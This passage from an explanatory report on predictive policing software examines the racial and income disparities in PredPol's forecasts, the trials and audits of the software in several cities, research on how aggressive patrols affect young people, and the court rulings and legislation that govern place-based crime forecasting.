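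| Group | Larger share in the most-targeted areas | Larger share in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

Income followed a similar pattern. Households earning less than $45,000 a year made up a larger share of the most-targeted areas in 27 jurisdictions, while households earning more than $200,000 did so in only eight.

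The average differences were moderate. In the most-targeted areas, the Black share of the population was 28% higher than in the jurisdiction overall, the Latino share was 16% higher and the white share was 17% lower. These seem to be relative differences, so in a city that was 20% Black, the most-targeted areas would be about 26% Black. Across all block groups, the median correlation with the number of predictions was −0.26 for white residents, 0.16 for Black residents and 0.27 for low-income households. These correlations are weak, but they varied a good deal between cities.

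Some individual cases were much more extreme. At Buena Vista, the low-income housing complex in Elgin where police had made 121 arrests, PredPol made 2,900 predictions in 29 months, or more than three a day, compared with 154 in a mostly white area about four miles away. Elgin's deputy police chief, Adam Schuessler, called this "bias-by-proxy". In 22 of the 38 jurisdictions, more than three-quarters of the public and subsidised housing sites were in block groups with more predictions than the median.

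About ten jurisdictions did not follow the general trend. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes fell on shopping centre car parks and sports fields in wealthy white neighbourhoods. The analysis counted these boxes towards nearby residents, although an officer there would mostly have met shoppers.

Block groups are also much larger than prediction boxes, so the reporters checked individual blocks in 135 block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 66% of these block groups, the most-targeted block had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the median block, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In one mostly white part of Northridge, Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where almost all residents were Latino. The check covered only 2% of the block groups, but it suggests that the main analysis did not exaggerate the disparity.

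PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He pointed to Jacksonville's surplus shifts and to reports generated after departments had stopped using the software, which the reporters had already removed. He also said that if some areas received more boxes, it was because people there "were reporting crimes at a higher rate".

### What would show that the targeting was wrong

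MacDonald's explanation could be correct, because if poor neighbourhoods have more burglaries, even a perfect forecast of burglary will put more boxes there. The Markup compared the predictions with who lived in each area but not with how much crime occurred there, so its analysis can't show that the boxes were in the wrong places. It found that the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident in all 11 departments that supplied arrest records. That could mean these areas had more crime, more police or both.

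A better test would compare neighbourhoods with the same amount of crime but different residents. Suppose a survey finds that two neighbourhoods each had 50 burglaries last year, and the program gave 300 boxes to the mostly Black one and 100 to the mostly white one. The department would have to explain that gap. If the first neighbourhood had 150 burglaries instead, the same split would look reasonable. The crime figures would have to come from a local survey because the program itself used police records.

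The test would also have to account for the cutoff in the program's ranking, because one cell may get a box every day while another with slightly less recorded crime never gets one. Buena Vista had 19 times as many predictions as the area to the north, so the program may have estimated a much smaller difference in risk than that.

For the same reason, small differences in reporting can matter. According to federal figures cited by The Markup, white victims of violent crime are less likely to call the police than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. If a rich and a poor neighbourhood had equal crime, the 12% difference alone would give the poor one about 14% more recorded crime (1 ÷ 0.88), which could be enough to put its cells above the cutoff. Other studies have found different reporting patterns,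 so this one may not hold for every city or crime.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The Los Angeles trial allows a narrower comparison, between PredPol's map and a police analyst's. Brantingham and colleagues compared whom police arrested in each division on days with one map and days with the other. The percentages below are shares of all arrests of Black, Latino and white people.

| Division | Map | Black | Latino | White |
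|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst's | 11.5% | 68.9% | 19.6% |
| Foothill | Program's | 10.8% | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| North Hollywood | Analyst's | 14.9% | 57.4% | 27.6% |
| North Hollywood | Program's | 14.9% | 57.5% | 27.6% |
| Southwest | Analyst's | 66.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% |
| Southwest | Program's | 67.3% | 30.0% | 2.7% |

The shares hardly changed, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.70). The fall in the white share in Southwest would be significant on its own, but one such result among the table's nine comparisons is not very surprising.

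Police made far fewer arrests inside the boxes. After an adjustment for the unequal number of days in North Hollywood, they arrested 82 Black people in the analysts' boxes and 182 in the program's. Arrests of Latino and white people in the boxes also rose, and the change in each group's share of arrests was again not significant (P = 0.40). Most of the additional arrests were of Black people, but the program may not have caused them. Its boxes covered places with more crime, where police might have made many of the same arrests anyway. To find out, the researchers would have had to count arrests in the program's boxes on days when officers had the analyst's map.

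The arrests could have been unfair even if the program changed nothing. If officers were already too quick to arrest Black people, they could have been just as quick with either map, and the shares would still have matched. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether the arrests were biased.

One way to look for such bias is to compare how often searches of different racial groups turn up something illegal. The Markup cites a study of millions of traffic stops in North Carolina, where police searched Black and Latino drivers more often than white drivers even though white drivers were more likely to be carrying something illegal. The Los Angeles study had no data on searches or on stops that ended without an arrest. Arrests make up only about 1.6% of the city police's 1.5 million yearly contacts with the public, so the study missed most of residents' encounters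 with police.

### Evening out patrols in Indianapolis

PredPol's founders also tested what would happen if a forecast had to treat racial groups equally. *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (Mohler, Raje and colleagues, 2018) applied an aftershock model to assaults, robberies, burglaries and car thefts in Indianapolis. The study fitted the model to crimes from 2012, then selected the 50 highest-ranked cells, each 300 metres wide, for each day of 2013.

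They measured each group's exposure to patrol as

exposure = average number of the group's members living in selected cells ÷ number of the group's members in the city

Depending on the crime, the study estimated Latino residents' exposure at 200% to 400% of white residents' exposure, and Black residents' exposure at 150% to 250%. Exposure is the share of a group living in selected cells on an average day, so if 1% of Latino residents and 0.4% of white residents lived in them, Latino exposure would be 250% of white exposure. The Markup's news article describes the gap as "up to 400 percent more", but 400% of the white level is 300% more.

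These figures come from a model that differs from PredPol's own software, though they are often treated as a result for it. The Indianapolis model used the number of residents of each race to help estimate the background rate, whereas PredPol's published formula uses only past crimes. The study also measured where patrols would have gone, because Indianapolis police were not following the forecasts.

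The researchers then added a penalty to the model for the squared difference in exposure between each pair of groups. This nearly equalized exposure for robbery and car theft, but for assault and burglary, Black and Latino exposure remained 20% to 35% higher than white exposure.

The adjusted model was much less accurate. The ordinary model's PAI was 30% to 250% higher, so for the same amount of land, the adjusted model captured 23% to 71% fewer crimes. Its PAI was still between 6 and 15, far better than chance. The researchers suggested that it might also beat a human analyst, but they didn't test one in Indianapolis, and PAI scores from different cities are hard to compare.

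Equal exposure is also a questionable goal. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 residents each, one with 40 robberies a year and the other with 10. If police spend 20 hours a week in each, the safer neighbourhood gets four times as much patrol per robbery. The researchers make a similar point. Evening out patrols can correct the error if biased arrests have inflated the crime figures, but if the victims are real, it takes protection away from them. MacDonald cited this loss of protection to explain why PredPol did not change its software. The company also didn't send the study to the police departments that used the software.

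### What more police meant for children in New York

Patrols in hotspots prevent some crime, perhaps 10% in the more careful experiments, but they may also expose residents to more police stops and stricter enforcement. Under Operation Impact, which expanded in January 2004, New York's police department sent about 1,500 recent academy graduates into "impact zones" it had chosen for their high crime. Supervisors encouraged them to stop large numbers of people and enforce the law strictly against minor offences.

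Legewie and Fagan (2019), in *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth*, compared changes in areas that were in the impact zone program with changes in areas that joined or left it at other times. Pedestrian stops rose by 33% and arrests for the most minor offences by 30%, while felony arrests hardly changed. Stops of Black people rose the most.

Just before the program began, violent crime was nearly 10% higher in these areas than in the comparison areas, and it fell to about 5% lower while the officers were there. Some of this drop was probably a return to normal after an unusually bad period. But violent crime rose again to the level of the comparison areas within two quarters after the officers left, which suggests the officers had an effect. Property crime did not change.

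The researchers also used the test scores of more than 250,000 pupils aged 9 to 15. For Black boys aged 15, a school year in an impact zone lowered scores in English by 0.15 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between Black and white pupils. Scores in mathematics fell by 0.08 to 0.13 standard deviations. The zones had no effect on Black boys aged 9 and 10, and no clear effect on Black girls or Hispanic pupils of any age. Black boys aged 13 to 15 also missed roughly one more day of school a year.

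There is fairly strong evidence that the policing itself lowered pupils' scores, rather than the crime that led police to choose the zones. Operation Impact mainly affected older Black boys, the pupils whom police stopped most often, whereas local violence lowered the scores of most groups by similar amounts. These boys' scores had also shown no unusual change in the two years before the program arrived.

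Chalkbeat's *Stop-and-frisk under Michael Bloomberg led more black students to drop out* (2020) describes research by Bacher-Hicks and de la Campa, who found that frequent police stops led more Black pupils to leave school early. In a separate paper, they found that the rate of stops had no effect on felony crime. An earlier study of Operation Impact, which Legewie and Fagan cite, concluded that the additional officers helped reduce crime but that the stops contributed little.

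None of this measures the effect of a prediction box. Impact zones could be as large as a precinct and lasted about a year on average, while officers in the Los Angeles trial stayed in a box for about 20 minutes and had no instructions to stop people. The New York results show what can happen when a department uses a crime map to decide where to make stops. PredPol's boxes tended to stay in the same places, so a department that used them this way could expose the same teenagers to stops for months.

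### Boys whom police had stopped

For *The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops* (2019), Del Toro, Lloyd and colleagues surveyed 645 boys, most of them Latino or Black, at six high schools in heavily policed parts of a southern US city. Every six months, they asked the boys about police stops, distress and delinquent acts such as theft. Over two years, police stopped 40% of the boys at least once while they were on foot.

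Boys who reported more stops also reported more delinquency 6, 12 and 18 months later, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier behaviour. Boys who reported more delinquency were no more likely to report stops six months later. Distress after the stops seemed to explain part of the link between stops and later delinquency, which was stronger for boys whom police had first stopped at a younger age.

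The effect was small, with a standardised coefficient of 0.10. Del Toro and colleagues interpret this as an increase in delinquency of 0.10 standard deviations for each stop, and of 0.50 for the 78 boys stopped five or more times. But a standardised coefficient normally describes the effect of a one standard deviation increase in the number of stops, not of one extra stop, so the 0.50 figure may be unreliable.

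Police did not choose whom to stop at random, either. A boy who began spending evenings on the street with older friends might both offend more and be stopped more often. Only a quarter of the boys completed all four surveys, and those who left after the first had reported more stops and more delinquency. The study is good evidence that stops don't reliably deter boys from offending, but weaker evidence that stops cause them to offend.

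An arrest can also affect a whole family. At Buena Vista, Jonathan King was waiting in the car park to give his girlfriend, Brianna Hernandez, money for their three children when an officer recognised him. The complex had banned King years earlier, and the officer arrested him for trespassing and for possessing a gun found nearby, which King said was not his. Hernandez later received an eviction notice, which she blamed on the arrest. Elgin requires leases to allow eviction if a tenant's guest is involved in crime. PredPol had issued a prediction for the complex at the time, but Schuessler said it had not led to the arrest.

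### What residents want

People in high-crime neighbourhoods often complain of too little policing as well as too much. The Indianapolis study cites research in which residents of poor Black and Hispanic areas were frustrated by how long police took to answer calls. In a national Gallup poll taken soon after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, 61% of Black Americans wanted police to spend as much time in their area as they already did, 20% wanted them to spend more, and 19% wanted them to spend less.

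These answers make it hard to claim that Black residents in general want fewer patrols. But the question was about police presence, and someone who wants an officer nearby at night may still object when that officer searches her son. The poll also covered the whole country, not specifically the blocks that the software had flagged.

Most residents had no chance to give an opinion on the software. Local advocates in at least six cities told The Markup that they hadn't known their police used it. One was a pastor in Haverhill, Massachusetts, who had chaired the city's task force on diversity.

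### Whether a box can help justify a stop

Under *Terry v. Ohio*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision, American police need "reasonable suspicion" of a crime to briefly stop someone. This is a lower standard than probable cause, so a forecast that falls short of probable cause might still contribute to reasonable suspicion.

The closest precedent is *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000). The Supreme Court held that officers may consider whether a person is in a high-crime area, but that presence there is not enough by itself to justify a stop. A prediction box could therefore count as one fact among several if a judge accepts it as evidence of a high-crime area.

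Lower courts have set some limits on stops in high-crime areas. Criminal Legal News reports on a case in which an officer told a group that anyone hanging out in the area would "get stopped". Police said the group was wearing red in a gang's territory, but the only red clothing on video was one man's shorts. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found no reasonable suspicion and rejected the idea that police could question everyone in a high-crime neighbourhood. Rutherford reports in *California Supreme Court* that California's highest court ruled that being in a high-crime area at night and trying to avoid the police did not justify a stop.

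Judges weigh all the circumstances of a stop together, so results vary. In April 2026, in a case that did not involve a forecast, the US Supreme Court reversed a ruling that a Washington, DC, officer had acted unlawfully when he stopped someone while investigating a suspicious vehicle (Poggio 2026, *Justice Jackson Faults Quick Reversal In DC Stop Case*). Momi writes in a commentary on predictive software that the Fourth Circuit is the only appeals court to have considered how such software bears on reasonable suspicion.

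Being in a predicted box should probably count for very little as a reason to suspect someone. In Southwest Division, about one of the predicted crimes happened for every 100 boxes. If 500 people pass through each box during a shift, that is one offender among 50,000 people. If offenders are five times as likely as other people to walk away from a patrol car, someone who walks away still has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the offender. The chance is far higher if an officer sees a man trying the doors of parked cars, but the box adds little to what the officer saw. A forecast of car theft also gives no reason to search a passer-by for drugs.

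A box may influence an officer more than these numbers justify. Brantingham and colleagues note the concern that officers who know they are in a predicted area may become more alert in ways that amplify their biases. Keene (2026), in *(Mis)Judging Suspicion*, argues that the label "high-crime area" can stand in for race when judges interpret ambiguous behaviour. A software-generated map could make that label look more objective even though the behaviour is just as ambiguous.

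Courts may also never learn that a case involved a predicted box. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Markup that prosecutors do not inform its members when prediction software has led to charges. The National District Attorneys Association asked some of its members, and none had heard of the software being part of a case. An officer can write "high-crime area" in a report without mentioning the forecast, and the defence would then have no reason to ask how often such forecasts are right.

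### Protecting victims without more stops

The best argument for sending police to the predicted zones is that people there suffer more crime. A family in public housing is less able to replace a stolen car or move somewhere safer, and violence near children's homes lowers their test scores. If police spread patrols evenly to avoid a racial disparity, some of the harm would fall on Black and Latino victims. The Pittsburgh trial also showed that patrols don't have to lead to many arrests.

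The case against these patrols rests on what officers often do once they arrive. A resident who has committed no crime may be stopped repeatedly, and her neighbours may face eviction because a guest was arrested, in return for a small reduction in burglary. She has little protection against mistakes in the forecast, because police records can overstate crime on her block and new patrols can generate more of those records. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Markup that communities with troubled relationships with the police need resources for basic social needs instead.

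The objection is much stronger against stops than against patrols. In New York, the additional officers seem to have reduced violence while the additional stops contributed little, so a department can't easily defend mass stops as necessary to protect victims. If it sends officers to predicted zones, it should tell them that being in a zone is not a reason to stop someone, and it should record every stop they make there, including those that end without an arrest.

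## How departments and governments have audited, dropped and regulated the software

Los Angeles police logged the time officers spent in PredPol's boxes. The city's police watchdog used the logs to look for an effect on crime and found that the department's two sets of figures contradicted each other. Thirteen months later, the department dropped the program.

### The Los Angeles review

The Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the city's police department, ordered a review in August 2018 after people at a public meeting raised concerns about the department's use of data. Its Office of the Inspector General completed the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* in 2019. By then PredPol was available across the city, but the department used it only for car theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles. The program drew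 on ten years of crime records, whereas the trials had used 365 days of records.

The inspector general wanted to compare patrol time with crime. The department's main dashboard, built by the data company Palantir, showed that officers spent 28,264 hours in the boxes in 2018, 41% more than in 2017. Vehicle crime fell by 3%. PredPol's own site gave very different hours, as the figures for two of the city's police areas show.

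| Area | Hours in boxes on Palantir's dashboard | Hours in boxes on PredPol's site |
|---|---|---|
| Devonshire | 3,877 | 901 |
| Harbor | 9 | 373 |

The Palantir figures relied on officers entering a code when they reached a box and closing it when they left, so an officer who forgot to log out kept adding hours. PredPol's site used GPS signals from patrol cars and counted any car inside a box, whatever it was doing there. The two boxes with the most recorded time in January 2019 both contained police facilities. The site also showed five visits of more than ten hours, although the officers' logs recorded them answering calls and working elsewhere in the area. Because of these conflicts, the inspector general did not compare patrol time with crime by area or by quarter.

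Accurate logs would not have settled the question either, because the review had no comparable places without boxes. The same problem affects its figures for Operation LASER, in which local commanders approved hotspots for extra patrol. In the first quarter of 2018, patrol time in those zones was 23% higher than a year earlier and violent crime was 2% lower. In the fourth quarter, patrol time was 17% lower and violent crime was 9% lower. Without comparison areas, these figures can't show whether the patrols affected crime.

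The GPS data were more useful for showing how officers used the boxes. In January 2019, cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes.

| Length of visit | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 56% |
| 31 seconds to 1 minute | 17% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 18% |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 3% |
| More than 10 minutes | 5% |

The average visit lasted about three minutes, compared with 20 in the trials. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because officers logged the trial visits themselves and the GPS also counted cars that were just driving through. Still, only one visit in twenty lasted more than ten minutes, the length above which stops had worked better in Minneapolis. If PredPol had no effect on crime in Los Angeles, the patrols may have been as much the reason as the forecasts.

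The inspector general inferred from the short visits that the boxes had little impact on residents. This is reasonable for a car that passes through in 20 seconds. But police visited nearly 200 boxes about once a day or more, and the data did not link visits to stops or arrests, so the inspector general couldn't tell what happened to people there.

It recommended that the department keep police stations out of the boxes, reconcile the two sets of figures, publish regular reports and look for independent evaluations. In October 2019 the department promised to set up a unit to oversee its data programs, consult community groups, and periodically release statistics on the people and places it targeted. According to Government Technology, Chief Michel Moore told the police commission that he disagreed with critics who thought the program unfairly targeted Latino and Black neighbourhoods.

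### Why three departments stopped

In a memo of 15 April 2020 quoted by BuzzFeed News, the Los Angeles Police Department ended its use of PredPol immediately, giving the city's financial crisis and the pandemic as its reasons. The software had been free to the department a year earlier, but Chief Michel Moore cited projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020).

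Hamid Khan of the activist group Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told BuzzFeed News that community organising, not the pandemic, had ended the program. The previous October, his group had collected the signatures of 450 academics against PredPol. Both explanations may be partly right. The department had to save money, and after the inspector general's review it had little evidence to justify this expense.

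Kent Police stopped using the software in March 2018. The official reason was a new policing model centred on victims and witnesses, according to Times Local News' *Police drop computer programme that showed where to send patrols*. Superintendent John Phillips also spoke to the Financial Times, according to BBC News' *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*. He said PredPol had been good at picking out likely crime locations, but that it was "more challenging" to show that the force had cut crime by acting on its forecasts.

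His account fits the program's good results in the silent tests there. The force had adopted it across the county after street violence fell by 6% in a four-month trial, but crime rose in the first full year. Police blamed the rise on officers who didn't know how to use the software. Neither change is strong evidence of the program's effect, since crime can rise or fall by that much for other reasons. A representative of Kent's officers praised the forecasts but said officers had less and less time to act on them.

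Andy Mills suspended Santa Cruz's predictive policing program when he became police chief in 2017, and the city council banned such software in June 2020. In the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020), Mills said the program could have been effective if police had used it to solve problems with residents, but they had used it "to do purely enforcement". Supporters of the ban focused more on race. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that the software sends police back to places they have policed before, which are often Black and brown communities.

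### What became of PredPol and HunchLab

PredPol and HunchLab both ended up with ShotSpotter, which sells microphones that detect gunfire. ShotSpotter bought HunchLab from Azavea in October 2018 and renamed it Missions. Azavea had just won Chicago's police as its largest customer, and its founder, Robert Cheetham, thought HunchLab now needed a major investment in sales and marketing that the company couldn't afford. Doubts about forecasting had little to do with the sale.

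Outside investors would have wanted a stake in all of Azavea, and HunchLab was only a small part of it. Cheetham also considered making HunchLab a separate company, but that would have been expensive and few investors were interested. Azavea was already paying for three other software products, and he thought it had taken on too many.

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over its engineers, patents and customers. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas* quotes WIRED's report that the company was "quietly acquiring" them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that such mergers let companies bundle their products, so a city that buys gunshot detectors may also end up with crime forecasts without a separate public decision.

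### The successor, ResourceRouter

SoundThinking now sells place-based forecasts as part of ResourceRouter, a program for planning patrols. *ResourceRouter Frequently Asked Questions* lists forecasts of gunfire, homicide, aggravated assault, robbery, burglary, car theft and other theft, with a separate model for each. Like HunchLab, ResourceRouter also uses data such as the weather, holidays and the locations of places that sell alcohol. It estimates where crime is likely and directs officers there, although the company describes it as an alternative to predictive policing.

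SoundThinking's most useful safeguard is a written list of crimes it will try not to predict. Its *ResourceRouter Crime Modelling Policy* (2023) excludes most Part II offences, including drug crime and prostitution, to avoid feedback loops. It also excludes crimes that patrols don't affect, such as domestic violence and shoplifting. PredPol had only advised departments to leave out drug offences, whereas SoundThinking says its program "will not model" crimes prone to this bias.

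The company's list of questions and answers rules out misdemeanours, but its policy makes exceptions for simple assault and vandalism, which are often misdemeanours. The policy also says to leave out "obvious locations" such as housing projects, but doesn't explain how this works. If the program left out a complex like Buena Vista in Elgin, residents would avoid thousands of predictions but lose whatever protection the patrols gave them.

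Other safeguards limit how long officers stay in a place and how often the program sends them back. These limits could spare residents months of daily patrols, but officers would sometimes be sent to less risky places. The company also says it logs the data used, the forecasts, and the time, place and tactics of each patrol. The Los Angeles inspector general could have used such logs to check what officers did in the boxes.

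None of these measures deals with victims who don't call the police. Gunshot alerts may also skew the forecasts. ShotSpotter planned in 2018 to update the forecasts with alerts from its microphones, which cities often install in only some neighbourhoods. If ResourceRouter counts those alerts, a street with microphones will appear to have more gunfire than an equally violent street without them.

In Worcester, Massachusetts, for example, the microphones cover only part of the area that receives boxes. Police there told the local newsletter Worcester Sucks, for its article *What is ResourceRouter?*, that the program marks a box on each of the city's 20 patrol routes. Officers visit each box three times a shift for 15 minutes, the length of stop that worked best in Minneapolis. Police call these visits community engagement patrols.

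SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter* page listed South Bend as a customer in July 2026. The city's police credit the program with helping to reduce violent crime, but the page gives no comparison with other cities. The Atlas of Surveillance's *Rocky Mount Police Department* entry lists that North Carolina department as another user but gives no date. SoundThinking reported more than 300 customers across all its products in early 2026.

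### What the law covers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The European Commission's guidelines treat place-based forecasts, such as a map that ranks grid cells by burglary risk, as generally outside the ban because they do not assess a particular person. If police then scored a man as a likely burglar because he lived in a high-risk cell, the ban could apply to that score.

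The Act's stricter rules for high-risk police systems also deal mainly with individuals, so they may not cover a plain crime map either. PredPol and HunchLab's makers drew the same distinction between places and people when they defended their software. The distinction does not protect someone whom police stop repeatedly because her street is in a box the software has marked.

Britain, which is outside the EU, is planning to forecast crime across England and Wales. In August 2025 the government announced an initial £4 million for an interactive map that would predict where crime will happen, and it plans to have the map fully working by 2030. The map would show places, but the plan is for it to use criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders as well as the locations of past incidents. In February 2025 Amnesty International UK had called for a ban on such systems, after finding that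 at least 32 police forces had used geographic crime prediction.

In the United States, rules aimed directly at place-based forecasts come mainly from cities. The Santa Cruz ordinance, *Chapter 9.85* (2020) of the city code, bans software that predicts "information or trends about crime", including its locations. The council can lift the ban by resolution if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that the technology protects civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias". Residents can sue over a violation after giving the city 90 days to correct it.

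Cagle called the ban "ironclad". PredPol supported it too, because its chief executive believed the software already met the conditions. Cagle is probably right in practice, since it would be very hard to show that a program trained on police records will not perpetuate any bias. But a future council could make that finding by a simple vote, and the ordinance doesn't specify what evidence the council would need.

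Oakland followed in January 2021 with a narrower definition of predictive policing. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) bans algorithms that forecast places or times with a high risk of crime, but exempts those that only map past crime, such as heat maps. PredPol's boxes moved so little in the Los Angeles trials that an Oakland commander could probably use a one-year heat map to legally send officers to much the same streets.

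### Matching remedies to failures

These departments had different problems, and no single rule would have solved them all.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on forecasting software | A city uses forecasts whose harms it cannot control | Patrols based on ordinary crime maps |
| Public audit | Officers ignore the boxes, or patrol logs are wrong | Whether patrols caused a change in crime |
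| Disclosure of crime types and weights | Minor offences shape the forecast without residents' knowledge | Crimes that victims never report |
| Accuracy test before purchase | The program predicts no better than a simple count | Whether officers can use the forecast to prevent crime |
| Randomised trial of patrols | Accurate forecasts do not reduce crime | Unfair stops, unless researchers record them |

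A ban is the surest way to end a particular program, but it would not have resolved the problem Mills complained about, because officers can treat every hotspot as a place for enforcement even when they work from a paper map. A city with that problem needs rules about stops, whether or not it also bans the software. A ban makes more sense where residents have no reason to trust the department to follow such rules.

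Audits are better for finding out whether anyone uses the software a city has bought. Plainfield's officers almost never went to the predicted places, and the council could have learned this from a few weeks of GPS data. But an audit needs the original logs, because a summary like the one on Palantir's dashboard can look precise even when the hours it is based on are wrong.

Disclosure would have helped in St. Louis County, where trespassing ended up in a forecast meant for serious felonies. A department could publish one page listing the crimes it predicts, the weight of each and the share of records that began with a call from the public, without the company having to release its source code. Cheetham wanted companies to go further and release their code, model settings and sample data.

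The rules for other surveillance technology in Oakland's ordinance are a good model for such disclosure. Before the council approves a new system, Oakland requires a public report on the system's data sources, its logic or algorithm, the alternatives, its cost and its record in other cities. Without such a requirement, residents may have to go to court to get information. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, notes that New York's police released records about their testing of predictive tools only under a court order. Local advocates who didn't know that their police used PredPol would also have learned about it through disclosure before purchase.

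Almost any department could afford an accuracy test. The company could submit its boxes each day for several months while officers patrolled as usual, and an analyst could compare them with boxes drawn from a simple count of the past year's crimes. If the program's boxes weren't clearly more accurate, the department would have no reason to pay for it.

Testing whether the patrols prevent crime is much harder. The trials in Shreveport and Philadelphia showed that a single city has too few crimes for a trial to detect a small effect, so several departments would have to run the same trial and combine their results. A national government could organise this more easily than a police chief. Britain could do it before its map is complete by choosing at random which areas receive the forecasts first.
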